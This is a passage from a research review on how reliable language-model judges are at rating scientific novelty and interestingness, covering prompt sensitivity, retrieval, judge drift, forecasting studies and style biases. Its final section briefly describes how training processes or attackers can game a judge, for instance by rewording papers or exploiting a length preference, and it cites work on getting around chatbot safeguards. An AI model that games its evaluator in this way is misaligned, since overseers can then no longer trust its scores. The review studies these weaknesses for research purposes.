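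The prompts might have changed how the judge reacted to writing style rather than how it assessed novelty. To test this, Sternlicht and colleagues had a model rewrite every idea as a plain two-part plan stating its purpose and mechanism. The accuracy gap between the prompts grew after the rewrite. On mixed pairs, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 90.3% with the reviewers in the prompt and 22.1% without them. On human-only pairs, the gap rose from about 7 points to about 21. Differences in wording and layout therefore do not explain the instability, although a rewrite cannot remove differences in content, such as how specific each idea is.

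The two tasks differ somewhat, since the judge predicts what reviewers said under one prompt and gives its own opinion under the other. A model could predict what reviewers like without applying their standard itself. But GPT-5.4 was only about 60% accurate with another version that still mentioned the reviewers and stated only that they had found one idea *more* novel than the other. The successful prompt would also be of little use in a search, where no reviewer has seen the ideas.

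A trial on human ideas alone would also have failed to show which judge was steadier, because GPT-5.4 would have looked more stable. On human-only pairs, removing the reviewers from the prompt lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by about 21, largely because Opus 4.6 then rated more than a third of the pairs as ties.

The 52.6 points come from comparing human ideas with generated ones, whereas a search mostly compares generated ideas with each other. Sternlicht and colleagues tested this too, using ideas from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family. Changing the prompt altered between 13% and 57% of the verdicts, depending on the judge, and usually a quarter to a third on average. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, Opus 4.5's ideas beat Sonnet 4.5's in 38% of pairs with one prompt and 67% with another. GPT-5.4 was much steadier here and favoured the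 same system with every prompt. The 52.6-point result is therefore not typical of what a search would face, but changing a quarter of the verdicts is still enough to change which ideas a search pursues.

### More reading, more reasoning and specialised checkers

Averaging over three times as many calls per pair narrowed the gap between GPT-5.4's two prompts by only about 6 points, from 59. This is what one would expect if the prompt shifts the judge's verdicts in the same direction every time.

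More reasoning did not help much either. Cutting the judges' reasoning budget from high to low lowered their scores by at most 7 points and usually made no clear difference. When GPT-5.4 judged human ideas one at a time, its macro-F1 rose from 66.6 to 72.6 with less reasoning.

Retrieval, which adds related papers to the prompt, seems a more promising remedy, since judging novelty requires knowing what already exists. Sternlicht and colleagues gave the judges five related abstracts per idea. On mixed pairs, Claude Opus 4.5 improved by about 16 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by about 12, but the other four judges did no better or did worse. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was allowed unlimited web searches. On single ideas in the mixed set, it reached a macro-F1 of 78. That was 11 points lower than Opus 4.6 scored with five abstracts, and it cost ten times as much.

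To find out why, the researchers read ten cases in which retrieval had turned a correct GPT-5.4 verdict into a wrong one. In one case, a human idea combined two known ways to measure the distance between probability distributions, and a reviewer had praised the combination. Without retrieval, GPT-5.4 classified the idea as a genuinely new synthesis. With a retrieved paper on each part, it classified the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients.

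Retrieval also led GPT-5.4 to accept ordinary ideas as novel. One generated proposal was to learn representations of taste and smell from images, language, sound and molecular structure. GPT-5.4 at first dismissed it as a broad mix of known components, but then called it novel because none of the five retrieved papers covered the whole idea. The prompt may have encouraged this by defining novelty in relation to the papers provided.

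A judge that relies on an archive, as OMNI-EPIC's does, could make the same mistake. If no archived task in its prompt matches a new task, it may accept one that it would otherwise have judged commonplace.

Sternlicht and colleagues found that two specialised novelty checkers did worse than plain prompts. They tested the Idea Novelty Checker, which retrieves, filters and ranks papers before giving a verdict, and the novelty check from the AI Scientist, a system that automates research. With the same underlying models, the cheapest plain prompt beat both by 8 to 29 points of macro-F1, and the checkers cost up to 32 times as much.

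### Better results on single ideas

Generated ideas were not always harder to judge. The table shows how the six judges scored with the standard prompt, which gives the judge the role of a senior reviewer and includes a warning not to credit haphazard combinations of common methods. Scores for single ideas are macro-F1, where guessing gives about 50, and scores for pairs are percentages correct.

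| Judge | Single ideas, human only | Single ideas, mixed | Pairs, human only | Pairs, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7 | 69.1 | 74.0 | 39.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.7 | 78.4 | 79.2 | 63.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5 | 88.9 | 82.5 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 83.8 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.4 | 64.5 | 83.8 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 70.5 | 83.1 | 77.9 |

On single ideas, four judges scored higher on the mixed set than on the human-only set, and the other two scored about the same on both. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a macro-F1 of 88.9 on the mixed set. The published scores imply that it accepted about 124 of the 154 novel ideas and about 4 of the 154 generated ones, which makes it a useful filter. Its macro-F1 rose to 92.5 when the prompt contained no criteria.

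In RINoBench, models almost never correctly called an idea "not novel", while here GPT-5.4's scores imply that it rejected every generated idea and more than half of the novel ones. The ideas and the scales differ, but a likely reason is that the standard prompt here asked whether an idea met the bar of a top conference and warned against being generous. If so, a designer can change the leniency seen in RINoBench by rewording the question. The effect of rewording is hard to predict, though. On single human ideas, removing the warnings raised GPT-5.4's macro-F1 by 10 points and lowered Opus 4.6's by about 7.

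A strict judge can also do well on single ideas and badly on pairs. If it considers neither a published idea nor a generated one novel enough, it correctly rejects the generated idea, but it may still pick the wrong one when it has to choose between them. The pairs also mix two kinds of idea, so any tendency to overrate one kind does not cancel out.

Ideas from stronger models are harder to judge. When the researchers replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas with those of other models, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, some judges did worse than chance at comparing pairs of ideas. Scores on single ideas declined less.

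### Experts and judges on research questions

In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) asked experts to judge research questions instead of full ideas, because experts can judge a question without working out whether a proposed method would succeed. Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions from 746 recent computer science papers. Language models reconstructed each question from its paper's contributions and the gaps the paper identified in earlier work. Human checkers reviewed a sample of 50 questions and confirmed that the paper addressed the question in every case.

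The models under test read the earlier papers that had influenced the authors, and each model wrote five questions. In 50 cases, two experts compared the authors' question with one from GPT-5.5, without knowing the source of either, and decided which was less obvious. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro judged by the same criteria.

| Who judged | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
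|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

Sinhahajari and colleagues call the judges' high scores for generated questions a "novelty mirage". But the comparison gave GPT-5.5 a large advantage with the model judges. Each judge scored the authors' question and five from GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 won if any of its five scored higher. If a judge gave the six questions different scores at random, GPT-5.5 would win 83% of the time. It won 82% of the time when Gemini was the judge. Scores ran only from 0 to 3, so ties complicate the calculation, but they do not remove the advantage.

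The experts compared the authors' question with only one of GPT-5.5's, so an expert with no preference would have chosen each about equally often. Much of the gap between experts and judges may therefore come from this selection effect, and Gemini's 82% does not show that Gemini prefers generated questions.

The selection effect does not explain why the experts preferred the authors' questions. One expert preferred them by 39 to 7, which is hard to dismiss as chance, but the other's margin of 28 to 19 could easily be random.

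Agreement on individual questions supports the same conclusion. In all four pairings of an expert with a judge, agreement was roughly two to four percentage points above chance, given how often each of them chose each side. Expert 1 and Gemini, for example, reached the same verdict in only 22% of cases, but chance alone would produce about 19%. The judges' verdicts were therefore very little help in predicting which questions the experts would prefer, though they were not the reverse of the experts' verdicts.

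### Narrow questions that look novel

The experts complained that many of the generated questions were narrow and looked like small changes to a background paper. Sinhahajari and colleagues first tried to measure this with embedding models, assuming that a narrow question would be closer to the papers it came from. But with one embedding model, the authors' questions had a higher average similarity to a single background paper (0.612) than GPT-5.5's did (0.590). The difference was larger, in the same direction, with a second embedding model.

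The likely reason is that embeddings mostly capture what a text is about, while narrowness is how much a question depends on one piece of work. Suppose a paper describes a method for teaching robots to cross bridges with gaps. The question "Does this method still work on wet planks at night?" adds new subject matter but depends entirely on that method. "How can robots learn to cross unreliable ground?" is much broader and may still be closer to the paper's main topic. An archive that measures diversity with embeddings could therefore count a series of narrow variations as diverse.

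The researchers then asked the model judges how much each question depended on the background paper's own method, data or results, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (entirely). Averaged over the two judges, the authors' questions scored 0.47 and GPT-5.5's scored 1.17. The selection also favoured GPT-5.5 here, because only the least dependent of its five questions counted, so the real difference is probably larger. The judges could detect this dependence when asked about it, although they had missed it when they scored novelty.

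Sinhahajari and colleagues also argue that narrowness strongly predicts which questions the experts find obvious. Expert 1's choice of the less obvious question matched the judges' choice of the broader one in 72% and 76% of cases. But Expert 1 and the judges both chose the authors' question most of the time, so chance alone would produce about 66% and 71% agreement. Agreement with Expert 2 was slightly below chance. The authors' questions were broader and, at least to one expert, less obvious, but the study does not show that one caused the other.

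A second experiment gives better evidence about the judges' taste. The researchers removed restrictive instructions from Gemini 3.1 Pro's question-writing prompt. The new questions were as broad as the authors', with a dependence score of 0.47 instead of 1.00. But with Gemini as the judge, their scores fell from 2.39 to 1.90 for originality and from 1.81 to 1.46 for non-obviousness. The best of five counted both before and after the change, so the selection effect cannot explain the drop. The judge seems to have rated narrower questions as more novel. This would be a serious fault in an open-ended search, because a narrow question about one paper's method is only a small variation on existing work.

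### How far human verdicts are a standard

These tests treat human verdicts as the right answers, but the two experts on research questions agreed with each other in only 60% of cases, when about 49% would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is about 0.21. When the same study compared Gemini's broader questions with the authors' questions, experts agreed in 54% of cases.

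If two experts agree 60% of the time, a judge that agrees with either of them that often is as good as a second expert by this measure. The model judges agreed with the experts 22% to 40% of the time, though the selection effect lowered those figures.

Benchmark designers mostly exclude papers on which reviewers disagree. Schopf and Färber discarded 2,875 of their 6,410 submissions, or 45%, because the reviewers' scores differed by more than one point. That figure somewhat overstates disagreement between reviewers, because they scored technical and empirical novelty separately and the rule also applied to differences between the two. Sternlicht and colleagues kept only papers from the top and bottom tenths, and only when no reviewers contradicted each other about originality. A judge's failures on such clear cases are more serious, but success on them is weaker evidence of how it would do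 on the ordinary ideas on which experts disagree, and a search would have to judge many of those.

Even when reviewers agree on a paper's novelty, they may simply be giving high marks for novelty to papers they think are good. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) used ICLR 2022 and 2023 papers on which reviewers agreed closely, taking the 100 rated highest and the 100 rated lowest for technical novelty, and did the same for empirical novelty. Sorting the papers into high and low novelty matched the conference's accept or reject decisions 93.5% of the time for technical novelty and 97.0% for empirical novelty.

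A judge can then look accurate without assessing novelty. Of the systems that Liu and Zhai tested on these papers, only RAG-Novelty came close to the reviewers. It has a language model rate a paper using information about similar papers, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with the reviewers' scores for technical novelty. But when the researchers replaced this information with that for a randomly chosen paper, the correlation was still 0.68. Among accepted papers alone, the correlation disappeared. The model was apparently recognising good papers from their titles and abstracts.

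The same doubt applies to Claude Opus 4.6's macro-F1 of 88.9, because the novel ideas in that test all came from accepted papers with top ratings. The problem is probably smaller there, because the reviewers had explicitly praised the ideas' originality and the abstracts contained no results. A judge that recognises quality might still help a search, since interestingness includes worth, but the search would need another way to check whether an idea is new.

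All of these verdicts also come from computer science, mostly from the reviewers of one conference. Schopf and Färber acknowledge that their benchmark reflects a particular reviewing culture rather than a universal notion of novelty. Gangloff's warning about evaluators from a single culture applies to the human judges here as well as to the models.

### Testing novelty without human labels

Liu and Zhai therefore propose a test that needs no human verdicts. A paper is novel only relative to earlier work, so they change the earlier work and check whether the score moves in the right direction. Let s(P, C) be the novelty score of a paper P, judged against a collection C of earlier papers. If the researchers add a copy of P to the collection, the score has to fall:

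s(P, C ∪ {P}) < s(P, C).

The tests don't require knowing how novel a paper really is. The researchers base them on three principles, which they call axioms: a paper's novelty score should fall as the collection covers more of its content, rise as the collection becomes less relevant to it, and fall as the collection moves later in time.

They applied these tests to about 100 papers in each of ten areas of AI research and counted how often each system's score moved in the right direction. An unchanged score counts as a failure, and a system that moved its score up or down at random would pass about half the time. The table shows three of the ten systems. One is a simple formula that measures the distance from a paper's embedding to that of the nearest earlier paper, and the other two use language models.

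| Change to the earlier papers | Nearest-paper distance | AI Scientist's novelty check | RAG-Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy | 100% | 70% | 28% |
| Add a paraphrase | 99% | 73% | 26% |
| Spread a quarter of the paper's claims over other papers | 66% | 50% | 24% |
| Replace the collection with one from a distant field | 100% | 89% | 29% |
| Replace the newest earlier papers with later ones | 42% | 40% | 17% |

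RAG-Novelty, which had matched the reviewers best, usually gave a paper the same score even when the collection already contained an exact copy of it. A judge of novelty needs to be sensitive to earlier work, and agreement with people evidently doesn't guarantee that sensitivity.

The formula detected copies and paraphrases almost perfectly, but it did much worse when the paper's claims were spread over several others. It also did poorly on 197 real cases Liu and Zhai found, in which a reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier one. Adding the named paper to the collection lowered the formula's score in only 25% of cases, because the score depends only on the closest paper in the collection, and the named paper typically ranked eighth.

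A language model can do better if it has to show its evidence. OpenNovelty, which cites the earlier papers its written assessments rely on, traced all the exact copies and at least 96% of the paraphrases to the planted paper. It also identified 76% to 78% of cases in which the researchers had spread the claims over several papers, and it raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered collections. Because of the cost, the researchers tested it on only 100 papers in two areas. But its success suggests that some failures of language-model judges come from how designers use them rather than from limits on what the models can recognise.

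No system reliably gave a paper a lower novelty score when comparing it with papers published later, even when some of them cited it. The nearest-paper formula mostly seemed to detect that the later papers used different language, which made the original paper look more novel when it should have looked less novel.

Liu and Zhai point out that a system could pass every test and still be a poor judge. The tests also do not measure worth. But they would be easy to adapt to an open-ended search, because the archive already serves as the collection of earlier work. A designer could plant disguised duplicates at intervals during a run. A falling detection rate would then show that the judge was getting worse at judging novelty, even after the search had moved beyond what human experts could assess.

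## Judges tested on outputs newer than or unlike their training data

Planted duplicates could reveal a judge getting worse during a search. Researchers can also test judges before a search by giving them material increasingly far from their training data and counting their mistakes. The ICLR 2026 ideas were probably newer than the judges' training data, but they were all about equally new, so they can't show whether accuracy falls with distance. A few other experiments vary the distance, though each measures it differently.

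### Judging answers from newer models

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured distance by the strength and age of the models whose answers a judge assessed. They had nine language models attempt competition mathematics problems. The weaker models, released between June and October 2024, solved 17 to 26% of the problems, and the stronger ones, released between September 2024 and March 2025, solved 42 to 50%. They then fine-tuned three of the nine as judges, in three ways each, without training any of them on its own answers. Each judge saw a problem with one right and one wrong answer from the same model, and was marked correct only if it picked the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

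All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points (3.6 on average). On multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the losses were at most 1.8 points.

Stronger models' mistakes may be harder to spot, which could produce this drop even if the judges had not aged. The study's preprint, *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (2025), also lists the three models' scores before fine-tuning. These untuned models lost 3.5 points on average when judging the stronger models' answers instead of the older ones, almost as much as the fine-tuned judges, even though they had never trained on the older answers. Difficulty could therefore explain most of the fine-tuned judges' drop, although the untuned models started at 31 to 41% accuracy and so had less to lose.

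Comparing judges on the same answers avoids this problem. Judges trained on newer answers beat those trained on older ones by an average of 4.1 points on the newer answers, but did about 1 point worse on the older answers. So matching training material to test material helps by a few points.

The judges had more trouble with new problems than with new answers. When they were tested on new problems from the same collection as their training problems, accuracy fell in 17 of 18 comparisons, by 4.9 points on average and by as much as 10.2. The models without fine-tuning lost only 0.3 points on the same problems, so difficulty explains very little of the drop. The fine-tuned judges had evidently learned things that applied only to their training problems. This is a concern for open-ended search, where nearly every artifact is a new problem in this sense.

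### What an update recovers

In planning to repair a judge with fresh human feedback, Zhang and colleagues assume that an update can bring it up to date. Singh and colleagues tested something similar by taking judges trained on older answers and training them further on newer ones. They used direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of good and bad verdicts. The table shows the judges' accuracy on the newer answers.

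| Model used as judge | Trained on older answers | Then updated on newer answers | Trained only on newer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

In Singh and colleagues' results, updating a judge recovered about half of the advantage of training one afresh for one model, and little or none for the other two. These accuracies don't support their conclusion that the advantage largely disappears after an update. The near-zero values they cite match the gain from the update, not the gap that remained afterwards. The updated judges did perform more evenly on old and new answers, but for two of the three this was partly because they got worse on the old ones.

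The update ran for about 1,000 training steps, compared with 2,800 for a new judge, so a longer update might do better. But each update may restore the judge only partly, which matters for a plan that relies on dozens of them.

### Fine-tuned judges and prompted judges

The judges in OMNI, OMNI-EPIC and QDAIF are general models that follow a prompt rather than fine-tuned judges, so the shelf-life results apply to them only loosely. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reproduce the verdicts in one set of examples. The model can learn to rely on any feature that accompanies the right verdict in that set, even if it is unrelated to quality. Length can become such a feature, as in Gao and colleagues' example of a reward model that favours overlong answers.

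A prompted model has no narrow set of examples to overfit, which is consistent with its very small drop in score on new problems. It may also be much less skilled than a fine-tuned one. On the older models' answers, Mistral-24B scored 41% with a prompt alone and up to 71% after fine-tuning. A designer may therefore have to choose between a mediocre judge that generalizes well and a better one that needs replacing.

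### Predicting results from after the cutoff

The strongest evidence that a judge can be right about things beyond its training data comes from forecasting. Researchers take a model whose training data ends at a known date, ask it which of two later ideas worked better, and check its prediction against the published result, which is a better standard than a reviewer's opinion.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that a single paper had compared, such as two ways to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The judge read a description of each method, without results, and predicted which would win on more benchmarks. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs from before June 2024, when its training data ends. They tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included at least one idea from after that date, and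 let it search only papers from before the cutoff. For 77.0% of the pairs, it chose the right method in both orders of presentation.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 51% with the same search tool. Wen and colleagues treat this as random guessing, which may be too harsh. A model that guessed separately for each order of a pair would score 25%, and only one that kept the same guess in both orders would score 50%. GPT-4.1's score also varied with what it read. In a trial on 600 pairs, it scored 42.0% without retrieved papers, 38.8% with abstracts and 53.0% with summaries of whole papers.

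The researchers also compared the system with 25 specialists in language processing. On 45 pairs, a majority vote of five specialists was right 48.9% of the time and the system 64.4%. The difference of seven pairs could be luck. The specialists took about nine minutes per pair.

To rule out leaks from published papers, Wen and colleagues tested their system on 33 comparisons between an unpublished idea and an existing method. A language model had proposed about half of the ideas, and researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The system was right in 21 cases (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak.

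Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, found a larger advantage over experts. Their BrainBench test uses 200 abstracts published in 2023, each paired with a copy in which a neuroscientist changed the result but kept the text coherent. A model's choice is the less surprising version, meaning the one to which it assigns the higher probability. Fifteen models averaged 81.4% accuracy at identifying the original, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts.

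Memorisation seems unlikely to explain why the models beat the experts. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, and a model trained from scratch on literature that excluded the test items also beat the experts. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the altered result, so they must have used the background and methods too.

### Later papers and other fields

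In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained judges to predict which of two papers from the same field and period would collect more citations. Citations are closer than benchmark results to what matters in an open-ended search, since a cited paper has usually contributed something to a later one, as a stepping stone does. The training set contained about 720,000 pairs published through 2024, and a separate test used 904 pairs from 2025.

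In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to predict which of two ideas would score higher on a given language-processing benchmark. They then tested it on pairs that differed from the training data in field as well as date. These were 705 pairs from 2024 or later in other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction. In both studies, a judge had to be right with each pair shown in both orders.

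| Judge | What changed in the second test | Accuracy on familiar material | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained on citations | Papers from 2025 | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | Papers from 2025 | 69.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained on citations | Papers from 2025 | 81.5% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, untrained | Papers from 2025 | 63.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on language benchmarks | Other fields, 2024 or later | 77.1% | 45.7% |
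| GPT-5, untrained | Other fields, 2024 or later | 61.1% | 46.0% |

The better of the two citation judges did no worse on papers from the following year, and the other kept most of its gain from training. The benchmark judge lost 31 points when the field changed, but GPT-5 also lost 15 on the same pairs. Scores fell partly because the second test included near-ties, which Mule and colleagues had excluded from the first.

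Comparing the trained judge with GPT-5 therefore roughly corrects for difficulty. The trained judge beat GPT-5 by 16 points on familiar benchmarks but only matched it elsewhere, so its special training gave it no advantage over a general model outside its field. The trained judge's accuracy outside its field may have been no better than chance. The trained judges picked the same idea in both orders for more than 85% of the familiar pairs, and a judge that consistent could score about 43% by guessing.

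Mule and colleagues' judges did better on 1,750 of Wen and colleagues' pairs, which come from several areas of AI. The best judge was right 67.5% of the time without further training. These pairs excluded ties and combined results from at least three benchmarks, so the winners were probably clearer. But Qwen3-8B came out in 2025 and may have been trained on some of the papers, so this tests transfer between subjects more than foresight.

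### How far away these futures were

None of these tests looked far ahead. Wen and colleagues' later ideas appeared within about a year of the cutoff, in papers at established conferences that compared methods on existing benchmarks, so someone had already decided the ideas were worth trying. Tong and colleagues' 2025 papers had at most about a year to collect citations, which is long enough to detect a fashionable topic but too short to identify most stepping stones. These artifacts were far from the training data in that they depended on later knowledge, but most were of a familiar kind. When Mule and colleagues changed the kind as well, the benefit of training mostly disappeared.

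A gap of several years may also matter. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, whose data ends in September 2021, on the same 6,000 pairs, and it reached only 53.7%. GPT-3.5 is a weaker model in general, so its older knowledge may not be the main reason. But Tong and colleagues' results show a similar pattern among models of similar size. Judges built on the newer Qwen3 kept their accuracy on 2025 papers, while most of those built on Qwen2.5 lost around 7 or 8 points. The newer models may already have known something about the topics of 2025. If so, some of their apparent foresight comes from more recent knowledge, and a judge that is not updated during a long search would gradually lose that advantage.

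A forecaster can also do well by relying on a trend that would be useless to a search. One of Mule and colleagues' judges often justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. It had the best accuracy of all their judges both in the other fields and on Wen and colleagues' pairs. Newer methods tend to beat older ones in most fields, so the rule carries over to new fields. In an open-ended search, it would rank every new artifact above the archived ones and wouldn't help choose among the new ones. Wen and colleagues found that their system didn't depend on recency, since its accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had won. But it tended to favour complex and specialised ideas, and was less accurate when the simpler or more general one won.

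BrainBench raises a different difficulty for judging interestingness, because it rewards a model for treating the true result as unsurprising. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* explains that in the versions of the test that GPT-4 wrote, the alteration typically reverses the direction of an effect. Suppose a study had found that a drug impaired memory when everything in the literature suggested it would help. The altered abstract would contain the expected result, and the model would probably choose it. A model can score 81% by predicting the usual outcome of experiments and still miss the exceptions, which are often the results most worth following up.

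Even with these limits, the tests show that a model can do more than repeat verdicts it has read. Trained judges can predict outcomes that nobody had published when their training data ended. So far they have done so about a year ahead, in fields where people had already agreed on what counts as success.

### Measuring distance from a known corpus

Dates and fields are crude measures of distance, because a paper from next year may contain nothing unusual. For models with public training data, researchers can search the data itself. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, did this for OLMo and Pythia, two families of open models that wrote stories, lines of poetry and solutions to practical problems. The originality o of a text is the share of its four-, five- or six-word sequences that appear nowhere in the model's training data. GPT-4o rated the quality q, which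 the researchers rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They then defined novelty as the harmonic mean of the two:

novelty = 2 · o · q / (o + q).

A text with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 gets a novelty score of only 0.18, while one with 0.5 on both gets 0.5. This scoring prevents gibberish from counting as novel. When Padmakumar and colleagues made a model choose its words more randomly, originality kept rising, but quality eventually fell so far that novelty fell too.

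GPT-4o's quality ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.53 to 0.62, depending on the task. For open-ended search, it matters most whether that correlation weakens as originality increases. None of the studies discussed so far measures how a judge's accuracy changes with distance from a known corpus. Such a test would be feasible, since Padmakumar and colleagues released more than 2,000 texts with quality scores and a record of the copied sequences. Researchers would need to add human ratings and replace GPT-4o with a judge whose training data is public, because the originality scores measure distance from the writing model's training data and GPT-4o was trained on different data.

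The measure would also need to capture more than wording. In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) altered how a language model picks its words, which roughly doubled the share of four-word sequences missing from the training data but made no detectable difference at the level of ideas. Ono Filho also cites a study in which experts considered only about 9% of the most original phrases creative. A familiar plot in unusual words counts as farther from the training data than a strange idea in plain words when distance is measured by unseen four-word sequences.

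Ono Filho found a related failure in the judge. A model writing a long text sometimes repeated its own earlier passages, but the judge received only about the last 600 tokens (word fragments) and scored many of the repeats as surprising. OMNI-EPIC's judge receives only ten archived tasks at a time, so it could make the same mistake.

### Agreement about alien creatures

*AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) measures how far an imagined creature is from life on Earth by its features instead of the wording of its description. Ten language models described creatures from other planets, using a task that psychologists developed for people. Three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, then checked ten features of each creature, such as its symmetry, reproduction and way of moving. A feature scores 1 if it differs in kind from life on Earth and 0 otherwise. For example,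 rolling scores 1, but having six legs scores 0 because they are still legs. The creature's distance is its total score, from 0 to 10.

The judges agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.913. This statistic compares the disagreement observed between judges, D_o, with the disagreement expected by chance, D_e:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The value is high partly because the creatures varied so much. When the prompt asked for something as different from Earth as possible, every model averaged at least 8.7, while under high gravity none averaged more than 4.2. Such contrasts raise D_e, the disagreement expected by chance, so the same observed disagreement gives a higher alpha. On sensory organs alone, alpha was only 0.422.

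Even perfect agreement would show only that the judges are consistent with one another. Suppose three judges each mislabel 20% of features. If their errors are independent, all three agree on 52% of the features, and a majority vote is wrong on about 10%. If they all make the same errors, they agree on every feature, and the vote is wrong on 20%. The three judges here may share errors because they learned from overlapping text, as Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen acknowledge. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen also removed each judge in turn and found that the ranking of the models hardly changed, but this test could not reveal an error that all three share.

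On BrainBench, Luo and colleagues found that models tended to have trouble with the same abstracts. The average correlation in difficulty was 0.75 between models, but only 0.15 between models and human experts. The models were right more often than the experts, but only the published results could establish this, because the correlations could also have come from models sharing a mistaken view of neuroscience. A judge's agreement with other models or disagreement with people is therefore not enough to show whether it is right.

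AlienBench has no such standard yet. A hundred people wrote descriptions of creatures that averaged 1.93 departures, fewer than any model's, but the same three judges scored those too. These people were paid online workers with little reason to write at length, and any feature a description leaves out scores 0. Biologists could check the labels by scoring a sample of creatures without seeing the models' scores.

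Even if the labels were correct, it would be unclear how far the creatures are from the training data. A crystalline being with a hive mind differs from life on Earth in several ways, but such beings are common in science fiction, and Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen caution that high scores may reflect memorised tropes. To test whether judges can handle unfamiliar creatures, researchers would need ones that are rare in fiction as well as on Earth.

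## Style preferences and gaming

Judges may agree with one another only because they prefer the same writing style. A judge may favour long or confident answers, whoever wrote them. It may also favour text that it wrote or has been told it wrote. Its scores may also rise because a training process or an attacker has exploited its preferences. Each of these can raise the score without improving quality, but they need different tests and would affect a long search differently.

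### Length, tone and polish

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) automates the rewriting test described earlier and uses it to measure twelve biases, including preferences about length, emotional tone and cited authority. Advanced models did well overall but still showed significant biases on some tasks.

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) had a language model reword human-written machine-learning papers paragraph by paragraph without changing the content. With 40% of the text reworded, the average score from a model reviewer rose from 5.69 to 5.94 out of 10, just short of the 6 needed for acceptance. That gain is nearly as large as the 0.28-point lead of generated papers over human ones in the same study. Some of the gain may be deserved, since clear wording makes a paper easier to follow. The reworded papers also started below the human average, so a second review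 might have raised some scores even without rewording, although scores kept rising as the model reworded more.

The preference for length varies between judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a bias towards longer answers in three of the four judges it compared. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) cites evidence of a possible bias against papers with short abstracts, but the generated papers that Li and colleagues' reviewer preferred were shorter than the human ones. So a designer has to measure this preference in the judge that the search will use. A single figure for agreement with people will not reveal such preferences, as *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* warns.

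Subject matter may also affect scores. Li and colleagues' reviewer gave lower scores to human papers whose abstracts contained more negative words, typically papers about risks, bias or limitations. About 5% of the human papers still fell short after five rounds of revision, though conference reviewers had given them middling scores and accepted one of them. The link between negative words and lower scores is only a correlation, because nobody rewrote the same paper in a more positive tone. If these subjects do lower scores, a search guided by such a judge might abandon whole topics.

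### Does a judge prefer its own work?

Many judges score their own outputs above those of other models, but those outputs may actually be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a fairer test, which uses questions the judge answered wrongly. It compares how strongly the judge favours its own wrong answer with how strongly it favours a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. A judge that is only unsure about a hard question will favour both. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 90% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods to this kind of uncertainty.

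Chae and colleagues removed prose from the comparison. Ten current models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions, and did so 30 times. The wording was the same for every model, but a simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

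The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing their source. Seven rated their own selections higher on average, one by more than a point. But some models made selections that nearly every judge liked. Two judges also hardly distinguished between selections, giving one of two adjacent scores at least 81% of the time. After the researchers left out those two judges and adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, the remaining self-preference was 0.003 points.

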